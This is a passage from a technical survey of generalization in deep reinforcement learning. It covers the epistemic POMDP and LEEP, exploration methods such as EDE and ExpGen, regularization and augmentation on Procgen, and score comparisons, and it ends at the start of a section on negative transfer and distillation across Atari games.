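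The formal argument uses two standard models: the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent can see everything relevant to its choice, and the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which something relevant is hidden. Let $D$ be the agent's experience of its training levels. Many versions of the full game are consistent with $D$, and they differ in what happens on levels the agent hasn't seen. The distribution $P(M|D)$ gives the probability of each version $M$. Ghosh and colleagues define the *epistemic POMDP* as an imaginary game in which every episode begins by drawing one version from this distribution. The agent sees the screen as usual but doesn't know which version it is playing.

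If $J_M(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in version $M$, its return in the imaginary game is

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M|D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

If $P$ reflects the real probabilities, this is also the expected return of $\pi$ at test time. The best policy for new levels is therefore the best policy for a partly hidden game, even when the real game hides nothing. Such policies generally use memory, because earlier events in the episode give clues about what is hidden. Without memory, the best policy may have to randomize its actions.

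The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is. Suppose an agent without memory has to guess between two answers until it gets the right one, and believes the first has an 80% chance of being right. Ghosh's group show that it should choose each answer with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Since $\sqrt{0.8}$ is twice $\sqrt{0.2}$, it should choose the first answer two thirds of the time. It then averages 0.8 wrong guesses, compared with 1.0 if it chooses the first answer either 80% or 50% of the time. If it always chooses the first answer, it never finishes in the 20% of cases where the second is right. An agent with memory can rule out an answer after one failure, so it averages only 0.2 wrong guesses.

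When an agent can't tell which version of a game it is playing, its best action can be one that isn't best in any version. Suppose that action A earns 1 point per step in the first of two versions and loses 2 in the second, that action B does the reverse, and that waiting always earns 0. An agent that knew the version would choose A in the first and B in the second. If the versions are equally likely and the agent has no memory, A and B each lose half a point per step on average, so it should wait.

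Ghosh and colleagues tested the guessing problem with pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the item, lost a point for every wrong guess, and could guess up to 20 times. The group trained DQN on 10,000 pictures. When DQN's first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess on every later try. The group compared it with an agent that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that worked through the remaining answers from most to least likely. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, but both alternatives did better than DQN on new ones. The group had given DQN the outcome of every possible guess for every training picture, so the failure wasn't due to poor exploration.

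PPO policies sample their actions, which gives them some protection on new levels. This may partly explain why Keshari's Miner agents scored worse than random play when they always took the most probable action. But Ghosh's group prove that general methods of adding randomness can still perform arbitrarily badly, because they don't account for what the agent is uncertain about. For example, an agent should move decisively in a maze that resembles its training mazes and explore in one that doesn't.

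Their own method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), estimates this uncertainty from disagreement. It trains four PPO policies, each on its own random selection of the training levels, and then combines them. For each action, it takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives, written $m(a|s)$, and rescales these values so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{m(a|s)}{\sum_{b} m(b|s)}$$

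Suppose one policy gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "right" 0.9. The combined policy uses the larger value for each direction, which is 0.9 in both cases, so it chooses evenly between them. If both policies give "left" a probability of 0.9, so does the combined policy. Training also penalizes each policy for differing from the combined one.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP in four Procgen games with 200 training levels. It beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and DodgeBall, and matched it in BigFish, where a fish must eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training to below its starting value, while LEEP's did not. An ensemble of four policies trained without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025)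 studies ensembles of networks trained to imitate another policy.

LEEP did less well in a larger comparison by Zisselman's group, which covered all sixteen games. It beat PPO on new levels only in BigFish, Heist and Maze. On new StarPilot levels, LEEP scored 3.2 and PPO scored 24.9. LEEP had barely learned the game, since it scored only 5.3 even on its training levels, where PPO scored 29.0. This is evidence against LEEP as a training method more than against the explanation of overfitting behind it.

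The explanation is also incomplete because it describes how an agent should act when it can't interpret a new level, but not why a particular network fails to interpret it. Ghosh and colleagues reply that some errors are inevitable with a finite training set. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a related proof that, for some families of environments, no learner can find the optimal policy for every environment without practice there. The paper instead seeks a single policy that does well on average and depends only on the current state, without the memory that the epistemic POMDP generally requires.

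### Places the agent never visited in training

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data by playing, whereas supervised learning uses a fixed set of examples. Once the agent has found a good route through a level, it mostly follows that route and learns little about the rest of the level. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) argue in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this leaves the agent unprepared for new levels, where a small mistake can take it into a situation it never met in training.

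They demonstrated the effect on a 5 × 5 grid. During training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach an adjacent corner, four squares away along the edge. At test time, it started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ of each action in each square, and stored the estimates in a table instead of a neural network. Without images or a network, the agents could not overfit to scenery.

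Jiang's group compared two ways of exploring. One agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. The other took the action that maximized

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is how often it has tried that action in that square, and $c$ controls how much it explores. The second term is large for actions the agent has rarely tried, so it keeps returning to them. Both agents soon found the best route from the training corner. Over 100 runs, only the one that explored systematically reliably found the best route from the new corner.

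This shows that exploring can matter even when it brings no benefit in training, but it is a weak test of generalization. The table stores what the agent learns about each square separately, so the agent succeeded in the new corner because it had been there before. Although an agent on an unseen Procgen level has no earlier visits to draw on, Jiang and colleagues argue that it will still meet familiar kinds of trouble, and will recover better if it has practised getting out of them.

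Their method for larger games, EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble), favours actions about which several copies of the value function disagree. Exploration can't reduce every kind of uncertainty. The value of the start of a Ninja level is uncertain because the agent can't tell which level it is in, and more visits won't change that. An agent that explored wherever values were uncertain would waste time there. Each copy in EDE therefore predicts a whole distribution of returns, which lets EDE separate this uncertainty from the disagreement between copies and use only the disagreement to guide exploration. Two older methods that used the total uncertainty did worse than plain DQN on Procgen, although they do well on Atari.

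On new Procgen levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the version of DQN it builds on, and its mean was close to IDAAC's. In Crafter, a survival game, Jiang's group replaced only Rainbow's exploration method and raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%. But Crafter makes a new world for every episode, so there is no fixed set of levels to overfit. The Procgen scores may also have improved partly because the agents learned their training levels better, an effect Jiang's group expects. The group doesn't claim that exploration is the only way to improve generalization, but it had received little attention for this purpose. According to *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most work on exploration aims at higher scores in games where rewards are hard to find.

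Zisselman and colleagues trained agents purely to explore, and this skill carried over to new levels in Maze and, to a lesser degree, in Jumper and Miner. In Jumper, the gap in performance between training levels and new levels was 8.5% for exploring and 27.5% for collecting the game's own rewards. In Miner, the gaps were 4.3% and 13.1%.

Exploring doesn't complete a level, so Zisselman's group built ExpGen, which combines the explorer with ten policies trained to maximize reward. If enough of the ten choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the explorer takes over for a few steps, which may bring the agent to a place where they agree. In new mazes, ExpGen found the cheese 83% of the time, compared with 56% for PPO and 66% for LEEP. In Heist, it got the gem 74% of the time, compared with 24% for PPO.

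These results support the explanation based on acting under uncertainty at least as much as the one based on too little exploration in training, since ExpGen explores new levels during the test. Zisselman and colleagues also trained single PPO policies on a mixture of the two rewards, which is closer to what Jiang's group recommend. The best mixture did better than PPO in new mazes but worse than ExpGen. Exploring at test time is risky when a wrong move is fatal, and Zisselman's group say it would need safeguards there.

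### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations can be true together. The network can recognize a level by its background, and training it to predict value encourages it to do so. Uncertainty matters once the agent meets a level it can't interpret, whether because it relied on the wrong background or because it never visited a similar place in training. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise distinguishes overfitting to the explored part of a game from following a misleading signal, and treats both as possible causes of failure.

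Researchers disagree about how far better image features could solve the problem. Those who focus on scenery try to make the network ignore irrelevant details. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this can never be enough, because an agent with limited training also has to cope with its remaining errors. Zisselman's group collected returns on new levels for methods that each had 200 training levels, and the results suggest that the answer varies between games.

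| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| DodgeBall | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

IDAAC, which is designed to remove level-specific information from the policy, greatly improves play in BigFish and in Plunder, a game of ships and cannons. On new mazes, it scores no better than PPO. The gap between its scores on training mazes and new ones is smaller than PPO's, but only because it scores 6.4 on the training mazes instead of 9.1. ExpGen shows the opposite pattern, improving play greatly in Maze and Heist but little or not at all in BigFish and Plunder. In Maze and Heist, the agent can't discard the information that identifies a level, because it needs the layout to find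 its way.

When IDAAC supplies the reward-seeking policies in ExpGen, the combination keeps nearly all of the improvement from each method. This suggests that the two methods address different causes of overfitting. It does not show which mechanism is at work in each game, because both methods change several things at once and ExpGen trains eleven networks instead of one.

In DodgeBall, where the player throws balls at enemies, none of these methods helps much. PPO scores 6.4 on its training levels and 2.2 on new ones. The best score in Zisselman and colleagues' comparison was 4.2, from UCB-DrAC, which randomly alters the images the agent sees during training. They suggest that the game may need a completely different approach.

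## Regularization, data augmentation and other remedies

Supervised learning had standard remedies for overfitting long before anyone measured a generalization gap in games, but researchers seldom used them in reinforcement learning. When an agent is tested on the same levels it trained on, as on Atari, reducing overfitting does not improve its score. CoinRun has separate test levels, so Cobbe and colleagues could try the standard remedies there. They trained IMPALA-CNN agents on 500 levels. Without any remedy, these agents solved 99.2% of their training levels and 80.3% of new ones, a gap of about 19 percentage points.

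### Five remedies in CoinRun

L2 regularization adds a penalty for large weights. If $J(\theta)$ is PPO's usual objective and $\theta_i$ are the weights of the network, training now maximizes

$$J(\theta) - w\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

With L2 regularization, each training step pulls every weight slightly towards zero, and a weight stays large only if the gradient of the training objective $J$ keeps pushing it away from zero. Patterns that many levels share provide this push more often than quirks of a single level. Cobbe's group tried values of the regularization coefficient $w$ up to 0.00025 and got the best results with 0.0001.

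Dropout switches off each unit of the network with probability $p$ during training, so the network can't depend on any one unit. The best value of $p$ was 0.1. Dropout reduced the gap less than L2 regularization did, and agents took longer to learn with it.

Batch normalization rescales each feature $x$ inside the network to $(x-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of screens. A screen's features therefore vary slightly with the other screens in the batch, and this noise makes exact memorization harder. At test time, running averages replace the batch statistics and the noise disappears. Cobbe's group added batch normalization after every convolutional layer and saw a significant improvement.

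Their data augmentation covered parts of each screen with rectangles of varying sizes and random colours. If an agent recognizes a level by one patch of scenery, the rectangles will often hide that patch. The augmentation also improved play on new levels, even though a rectangle could presumably cover the squares in the corner that show the character's velocity.

Combining L2 regularization, batch normalization and data augmentation with randomly colored rectangles gave only slightly better results than the best of the three alone. Cobbe et al. took this as a hint that all three address similar causes of overfitting.

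Cobbe's group tried two ways of adding randomness to the agent's actions, and both improved play on new levels by a similar amount, more than any other remedy. One replaced the agent's choice with a random action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. The other increased PPO's entropy bonus, a term $k_H H$ in the objective that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. (The ordinary agents already had a small bonus, with $k_H = 0.01$.) Jiang's group later suggested that randomness helps because an agent knocked off its usual route learns about more of the level. However, Zhang's group had found only a modest benefit from random actions in mazes, and Cobbe's group expected the effect to vary a lot between games. Cobbe's group also had little success combining randomness with the other remedies, and didn't know why.

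Cobbe's group trained agents with L2 regularization for 256 million steps, and those with dropout or extra randomness for 512 million because they learned more slowly. This doesn't affect the finding that randomness helps, since the group compared those agents with ordinary ones over the same 512 million steps. But it weakens the ranking, because some of the lead that randomness had over L2 regularization could come from the extra training. Dropout, however, had the same extra steps and still did worse than L2. To settle the order, the group would have had to train every agent for 512 million steps. They also showed the sizes of these effects only in charts, each based on three to five runs.

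### Regularization on Atari

In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested regularization on Atari 2600 games. Many have built-in modes and difficulty settings that change some details of the game, so an agent can train on one version and be tested on another. According to Cobbe and colleagues, L2 regularization and dropout helped DQN learn features that were useful beyond the training version.

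Farebrother and colleagues argued that these modes are free of experimenters' bias, presumably because the game's makers designed them rather than the researchers. They also continued training in the new version and examined how regularization affected this fine-tuning. New CoinRun levels come from the same generator as the training levels, but a new Atari mode can change how the game works, so a drop in score may reflect a harder game as well as overfitting. There are also far too few modes to measure how performance changes as the number of training levels grows from 100 to 10,000.

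### Why altered images can spoil a PPO update

Data augmentation is simple in supervised learning. A tilted photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the correct answer stays the same. PPO has no correct answers to learn from. It relies on the ratio $r$ between an action's new probability and its old one, which is 1 at the start of each update. If the program alters the stored screens before the update, but keeps the old probabilities, it computes a different ratio:

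$$r' = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|f(s))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

where $f(s)$ is the altered screen. Suppose the agent jumped with probability 0.5 and the jump went badly. On the altered screen, the same network gives jumping a probability of 0.3, so $r'$ is 0.6 before the agent has learned anything. PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ stops lowering a probability once the ratio falls below 0.8. It therefore treats the bad jump as already corrected and does nothing about it. Likewise, if the altered screen raises the probability to 0.7, $r'$ is 1.4, above the upper limit of 1.2, and a good jump gets no encouragement.

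The agent could also play on altered screens, which would make the two probabilities match again. But it would then have to collect all its experience from damaged images.

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem with a method called DrAC. It applies the PPO update to the original screens and uses the altered ones only in a separate penalty:

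$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

$$G_\pi = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a|f(s))}, \qquad G_V = \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2$$

$G_\pi$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the two screens. It is zero when they are the same. $G_V$ is zero when the value function predicts the same future reward for both screens. $\alpha_r$ sets the strength of the penalty, which trains the network to give similar outputs for the two screens without changing what PPO learns from the agent's play.

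DrAC still needs someone to choose $f$. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues tried eight alterations:

- **Position and shape:** cropping, flipping and rotating the screen.
- **Missing areas:** covering rectangles with black or with random colours.
- **Colour:** removing it, shifting it at random, or passing the screen through a random convolution.

Cropping worked best in half of the Procgen games. Choosing each game's alteration by its results on test levels would make those levels part of the training process, so such a score is better read as an upper limit. The UCB-DrAC version chooses during training, using the same kind of rule as the exploring agent in Jiang's grid. It favours alterations that have recently led to high returns and adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried.

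### Other ways to alter the screen

Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, use the same kinds of alteration without DrAC's extra penalty. Their method, RAD, did better on three Procgen games (BigFish, StarPilot and Jumper) than PPO trained on twice as many levels. Cropping the image, covering rectangles of it and shifting its colours were among the alterations that helped. RAD also quadrupled the scores of SAC, another learning algorithm, on a set of simulated control tasks. That benchmark measures how well an agent learns from a limited number of steps, so augmentation can evidently speed up learning as well as reduce overfitting. Faster learning may also explain some of RAD's improvement on Procgen.

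*Network Randomization* (2019) passes each screen through a small convolutional layer with random weights, which changes colours and textures but mostly preserves the layout. A penalty with a weight of 0.002 encourages the network to compute similar features for the original and altered screens. Training skips the random layer 10% of the time, so the agent also learns from normal screens. At test time, the method averages over ten random layers. The tests used three environments (CoinRun, a 3D maze and a robot-control task) with backgrounds, objects and floors in styles absent from training. Success on these tests shows that the agent can ignore unfamiliar scenery, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can handle unfamiliar layouts, which are also part of the usual generalization gap.

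*Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020) proposes a method called mixreg, which blends two screens $s_i$ and $s_j$ and also blends their training targets:

$$\tilde{s} = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)s_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Mixreg trains the network on blends of two screens, with their target values blended in the same proportion. If the first screen has a target value of 8, the second has 4, and the first screen's weight $\lambda$ is 0.75, the network should predict 7 for the blend. Blending only the screens did not always help, possibly because neither original target is right for a mixture. Blending the targets too produced smoother value functions in six Procgen games. DrAC instead trains the network to give the same output for an altered screen as for the original.

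These methods are hard to rank because their tests differ. RAD's Procgen results cover three games and DrAC's cover all sixteen, while random convolutions were tested on new visual styles. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2022) gives more complete figures for random cropping, with separate scores on training and new levels in every game.

### When an alteration hides something important

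Altering the screen image helps only if the right action stays the same, and that depends on the game. In Heist, removing colour makes it much harder for the agent to tell which key opens which lock. In CoinRun, flipping the screen left to right without reversing the action teaches the agent to walk away from the coin.

Cetin and colleagues found cases where cropping, usually the safest augmentation, greatly hurts performance. The table gives returns on the easy setting with 200 training levels.

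| Game | PPO: training | PPO: new | With cropping: training | With cropping: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| BossFight | 8.2 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Chaser | 6.6 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Heist | 7.4 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

In BossFight and Chaser, the agents lost more than half of their return on new levels. They lost as much on their training levels, so their play got worse overall, not just their generalization. Cetin's group don't identify the cause. Cropping may have removed something near the edge of the screen that the agents need in these games, or it may have interfered with PPO's updates.

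### A smaller gap or better play

In Heist, cropping shrank the gap in return between training and new levels from 4.5 to 0.6, mostly because the agents got the gem in 42% of their training levels instead of 74%. Their return on new levels rose only from 2.9 to 3.6, and random play earned 3.15 in Keshari's test.

The same thing happened across the whole suite. These are normalized scores averaged over all sixteen games and five runs:

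| Agent | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| PPO with random cropping | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Hyperbolic PPO | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Hyperbolic PPO, smaller | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Cropping more than halved the gap between scores on the training levels and scores on new levels, but about 95% of the reduction came from lower training scores. The smaller hyperbolic agent had a larger gap than the agent with cropping, but it played much better on both sets of levels, so it is the better choice for handling new levels.

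Cetin and colleagues' agents represent game situations in hyperbolic space. From any point in a game, the possible futures branch like a tree, and the number of branches grows exponentially. Hyperbolic space can hold such a tree in a few dimensions with little distortion because its volume also grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much faster than that of ordinary space. Cetin's group hoped that the network would give less weight to background colour, which doesn't branch.

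The first hyperbolic agents learned poorly because their training updates became enormous. Rescaling the features and adding spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input, solved this problem. Spectral normalization did not improve an ordinary network, which suggests that the hyperbolic geometry matters. The smaller hyperbolic agent represents each situation with 32 numbers. Hyperbolic agents trained on 100 levels of FruitBot or 50 levels of StarPilot also did better than PPO trained on 200.

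### Changing what the network can use

Trumpp and colleagues used average pooling, which discards most of the information about where a feature is on the screen. It reduced the gap between scores on training levels and new levels in the desirable way, by raising scores on new levels rather than lowering them on training levels.

Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, also try to make the network ignore unnecessary information. One existing method trains a second network to mask irrelevant pixels, but they point out that this second network is also trained only on the training levels, so it may mask the wrong pixels on new ones.

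Their own network uses attention. It divides the screen into regions and calculates how much each region should influence every other one. For each pair of regions $i$ and $j$, a learned score $q_{ij}$ gives the probability of keeping the connection:

$$P(\text{keep}_{ij}) = \sigma(q_{ij} + \beta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\beta$ affects how many connections the network keeps at the start of training. In the first layer, the decision about a pair depends only on the features of those two regions, so changes elsewhere on the screen can't disturb it. Information can also pass through several layers by way of other regions. The method therefore counts all the open paths from the screen to the output, and adds a penalty

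$$\left(\alpha - \frac{\text{open paths}}{\text{possible paths}}\right)^2$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the network aims to use 5% of the paths.

The effect is greatest in DodgeBall, where methods such as IDAAC and ExpGen had helped little. On new levels, Horsch and colleagues' sparse agents scored 11.0, compared with 4.9 for agents that covered pixels, 3.9 for agents with unrestricted attention and 2.2 for ordinary PPO agents. In the group's attention maps, the unrestricted network attends to several enemies and to walls that could identify the level, while the sparse one attends mainly to the player's surroundings.

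The sparse agents also earned 13.2 on their training levels, compared with 6.9 for ordinary PPO, so they did not sacrifice training performance to generalize. The higher training score also means that the method may work partly by helping agents learn faster.

### Changing how the agent learns

Some recent methods change the learning process and keep the image network as it is. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, for example, improves Q-learning. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's return by adding the reward just received to the highest estimate for the next situation. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and each update passes the error on to the next.

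The new method trains several networks and uses one to choose the next action and another to estimate its value, so that the two are less likely to share the same error. It also resets a layer when a few of its weights grow far larger than the rest. With 200 training levels, its average normalized score on new levels was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for PPO. The improvement was largest in BigFish, DodgeBall and StarPilot, while Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult. Because these scores cover only new levels, they don't show whether the gap between training and new levels became smaller.

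Other researchers run PPO on more copies of the game in parallel. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) compares adding copies with running each copy for longer, both of which collect more data in each round of training. Both improved scores in BigFish and StarPilot, but adding copies helped more. Separate copies can be at very different points in the game, so their data can be more varied than successive steps in one copy, which resemble each other.

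According to Keshari's summary of *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026), PPO often stops improving before it has solved a task, and running more copies of the game in parallel can prevent this. However, more copies do not add training levels. If a game has 200 levels, a million copies put an average of 5,000 on each level, which gives the agent more experience of those levels but none of any others.

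Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, tried to reward generalization directly. They trained 3,000 small CoinRun agents on 20 levels each, tested them on 500 unseen levels, and trained a second network to predict an agent's test score from statistics of its weights. Predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.57. They then added the predicted score to PPO's objective, and the resulting agents did better on new levels than agents trained with ordinary PPO. But the predictor was trained on test results from many additional levels, so the method is a poor comparison for those, like ordinary PPO, that use only their training levels.

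### Which scores are comparable

Studies that follow the 200-level protocol report results on different scales. Raileanu and Fergus gave scores relative to PPO, which can't be compared with normalized scores. The two scales can give very different results for the same method. In Cetin and colleagues' experiments, random cropping raised the return on new levels of BigFish by about 800%, because PPO had scored so little there. Averaging the percentage changes across all sixteen games gives an improvement of about 51%, but the average normalized score rose by only 2%.

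The PPO baseline also varies between studies. Its return on new StarPilot levels was 26.6 in Cetin and colleagues' study and 42.6 in Horsch and colleagues'. A new method with a return of 35 would beat the first baseline but not the second, so the safest comparison is with the baseline from the same study. Averages over many games vary less. PPO's average on new levels was 0.35 in Cetin and colleagues' study and 0.33 in the Q-learning paper.

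The studies by Cetin's and Horsch's groups have ten games in common and report returns on both sets of levels. The next table shows these returns, normalized with the constants for the easy setting and averaged over the ten games.

| Study | Agent | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cetin and colleagues | PPO | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Cetin and colleagues | PPO with random cropping | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
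| Cetin and colleagues | Hyperbolic PPO, smaller | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Horsch and colleagues | PPO | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Horsch and colleagues | Unrestricted attention | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Horsch and colleagues | Sparse attention | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

Sparse attention scores highest on both training and new levels, but its gap is still 0.24, about four fifths of PPO's gap in the same study. Its agents keep about 70% of their training score on new levels, while PPO agents keep about half. In each study, the agent with the smallest gap does not score highest on new levels. Cropping looks better here than in the earlier table because the ten games exclude BossFight, where cropping hurt performance badly.

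### Where the gap remains

The average hides large differences between games. These are the returns of Horsch and colleagues' PPO and sparse agents after 25 million steps:

| Game | PPO: training | PPO: new | Sparse: training | Sparse: new | Sparse: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaper | 4.1 | 3.7 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| CoinRun | 9.8 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 0.7 |
| StarPilot | 44.7 | 42.6 | 48.6 | 46.4 | 2.2 |
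| BigFish | 9.7 | 2.4 | 26.5 | 21.6 | 4.9 |
| Heist | 7.4 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Maze | 9.3 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

Little of the gap between training and new levels remains in Leaper, CoinRun and StarPilot. It is still noticeable in BigFish, but the sparse agents score nine times as high as PPO on new levels. Agents have improved far less in Heist and Maze. The sparse agents find the cheese in 98% of training mazes and 54% of new ones, and they get the gem in 84% of training levels in Heist and 41% of new ones. ExpGen, which explores during the test, did considerably better in both games in Zisselman's study.

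Horsch's group also varied how much of the screen the network could use. In DodgeBall, every degree of sparsity they tried improved play on new levels, since the agent mostly needs to know what is near it. In Maze, sparsity helped much less, because finding a route requires information from almost the whole screen.

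## Negative transfer when one network learns many Atari games

Researchers who test a method on all of Procgen normally train sixteen separate networks, one per game. A single network that learns many games at once can suffer from negative transfer, meaning that it plays a game worse than a network trained only on that game. Most of the evidence comes from Atari games, which differ in rules, graphics and scoring.

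Let $S_i^{\text{joint}}$ be the score on game $i$ of a network that learned several games, and $S_i^{\text{alone}}$ the score of a network that learned only game $i$. The effect of the other games is

$$T_i = S_i^{\text{joint}} - S_i^{\text{alone}}$$

Transfer is negative when $T_i < 0$ and positive when $T_i > 0$. The definition also covers a network that learned other games first and then trained on game $i$.

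$T_i$ isolates the effect of the other games only if everything else is equal, and "equal" can be defined in more than one way. If each single-game network trains on 200 million frames, the joint network could train on 200 million frames of every game or 200 million in total. It could have as many weights as one single-game network or as many as all of them combined. The learning algorithm and tuning effort should match too. If any of these conditions isn't matched, the comparison can show a difference that the other games did not cause.

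### Reward scale, conflicting gradients and limited capacity

Games can interfere with each other simply because they keep score differently. In a basic algorithm with a policy $\pi$ and a value function $v$, the agent plays, collects a return $G$, and changes its weights by amounts proportional to

$$(G - v(s))\,\nabla \ln \pi(a|s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (G - v(s))\,\nabla v(s)$$

where $\nabla$ marks the direction in weight space that raises the quantity after it. Both changes grow in proportion to the size of the return.

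Suppose returns are about 1 in game A and about 1,000 in game B. An untrained value function predicts roughly 0 in both, so B's updates start out about 1,000 times as large as A's. The imbalance persists during training. If the value function is later wrong by 10% in each game, its errors are 0.1 and 100, and its squared errors are 0.01 and 10,000. Reducing B's error from 100 to 99 lowers the total squared error by 199, while predicting A perfectly would lower it by only 0.01. The network therefore keeps improving its predictions for B and hardly learns A.

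The usual remedy for differing reward scales on Atari is reward clipping, which cuts every reward to the range from −1 to 1. An agent that earns 10 points for a small enemy and 1,000 for a large one then gets 1 for either, so it learns to collect rewards often rather than seek large ones. Returns also still differ between games with frequent rewards and games with rare ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, a clipped reward of 1 at every step adds up to a return of 100, but a single reward 100 steps away gives only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

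Even when two games have rewards on the same scale, they can require different changes to the same weights. In a network with two weights, game A might improve fastest if the weights changed by (3, 1), and game B if they changed by (−1, 1). Joint training adds these changes to get a step of (2, 2). To first order, the effect on each game is the dot product of this step with the game's own preferred change. For A it is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8, and for B it is −1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 0, so B makes no progress. Researchers call this a gradient conflict and measure it by the cosine of the angle between the two preferred changes, which is negative when they conflict (here about −0.45). Differences in reward scale can turn a mild conflict into a harmful one. If A's rewards were 1,000 times larger, the combined step would be (2999, 1001), the dot product for B would be −1,998, and B would get worse.

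The remaining cause is limited capacity. A network has a fixed number of weights, and features that detect the ball in *Pong* may be useless in a game about driving. If capacity is the problem, a larger joint network should lose less performance.

### Learning from experts

In *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) used DQN to train one network on eight Atari games at once. The network often did reasonably well in a few games, such as *Boxing* and *Enduro*, but made little or no progress in others, including *Breakout* and *Pong*. They then gave each game its own final layers, so that the games shared only the convolutional layers, but this hardly helped.

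Distillation worked much better. In this approach, a "student" network learns to imitate "expert" networks that have already trained, here one DQN for each game. A DQN estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ of every action. Parisotto and colleagues found it difficult to copy these estimates directly, because their range varies so much between games. Actor-Mimic first turns them into probabilities,

$$\pi_E(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q_E(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q_E(s,b)/\tau}}$$

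with $\tau = 1$, and trains the student to minimize

$$-\sum_a \pi_E(a|s)\,\ln \pi_{\text{student}}(a|s)$$

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 in every game, so games with large returns have much less of an advantage. The student also gets a target at every step, without waiting for a reward. It chooses most of the actions during training, so the experts' targets cover the situations it reaches.

The student had the same architecture as each expert and trained on 25 million frames per game, while the experts trained on up to 50 million. The table gives the student's score as a percentage of the expert's, first for the average over the last ten tests and then for the best single test.

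| Game | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 288% | 108% |
| Breakout | 127% | 98% |
| Enduro | 109% | 85% |
| Boxing | 94% | 93% |
| Pong | 78% | 93% |
| Space Invaders | 68% | 64% |
| Crazy Climber | 59% | 63% |
| Seaquest | 28% | 24% |

Parisotto and colleagues describe the student as close to expert level in seven of the eight games, which seems generous for *Crazy Climber* and *Space Invaders*. The three averages above 100% are also less impressive than they look. The *Atlantis* expert was very unstable. It averaged 57,279 points over its last ten tests but had once scored 541,000, and the student beat that higher score by only 8%. Still, one network of ordinary size could hold fairly good policies for most of these games, so limited capacity can't be the main reason the jointly trained DQN failed to learn *Pong* or *Breakout*.

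Later methods, including *Distral* (2017), also use distillation. Distillation avoids some of the problems with training one network on many games from reward, but most of the reward-based learning still happens in separate networks.

### Practice on other games can help or hurt

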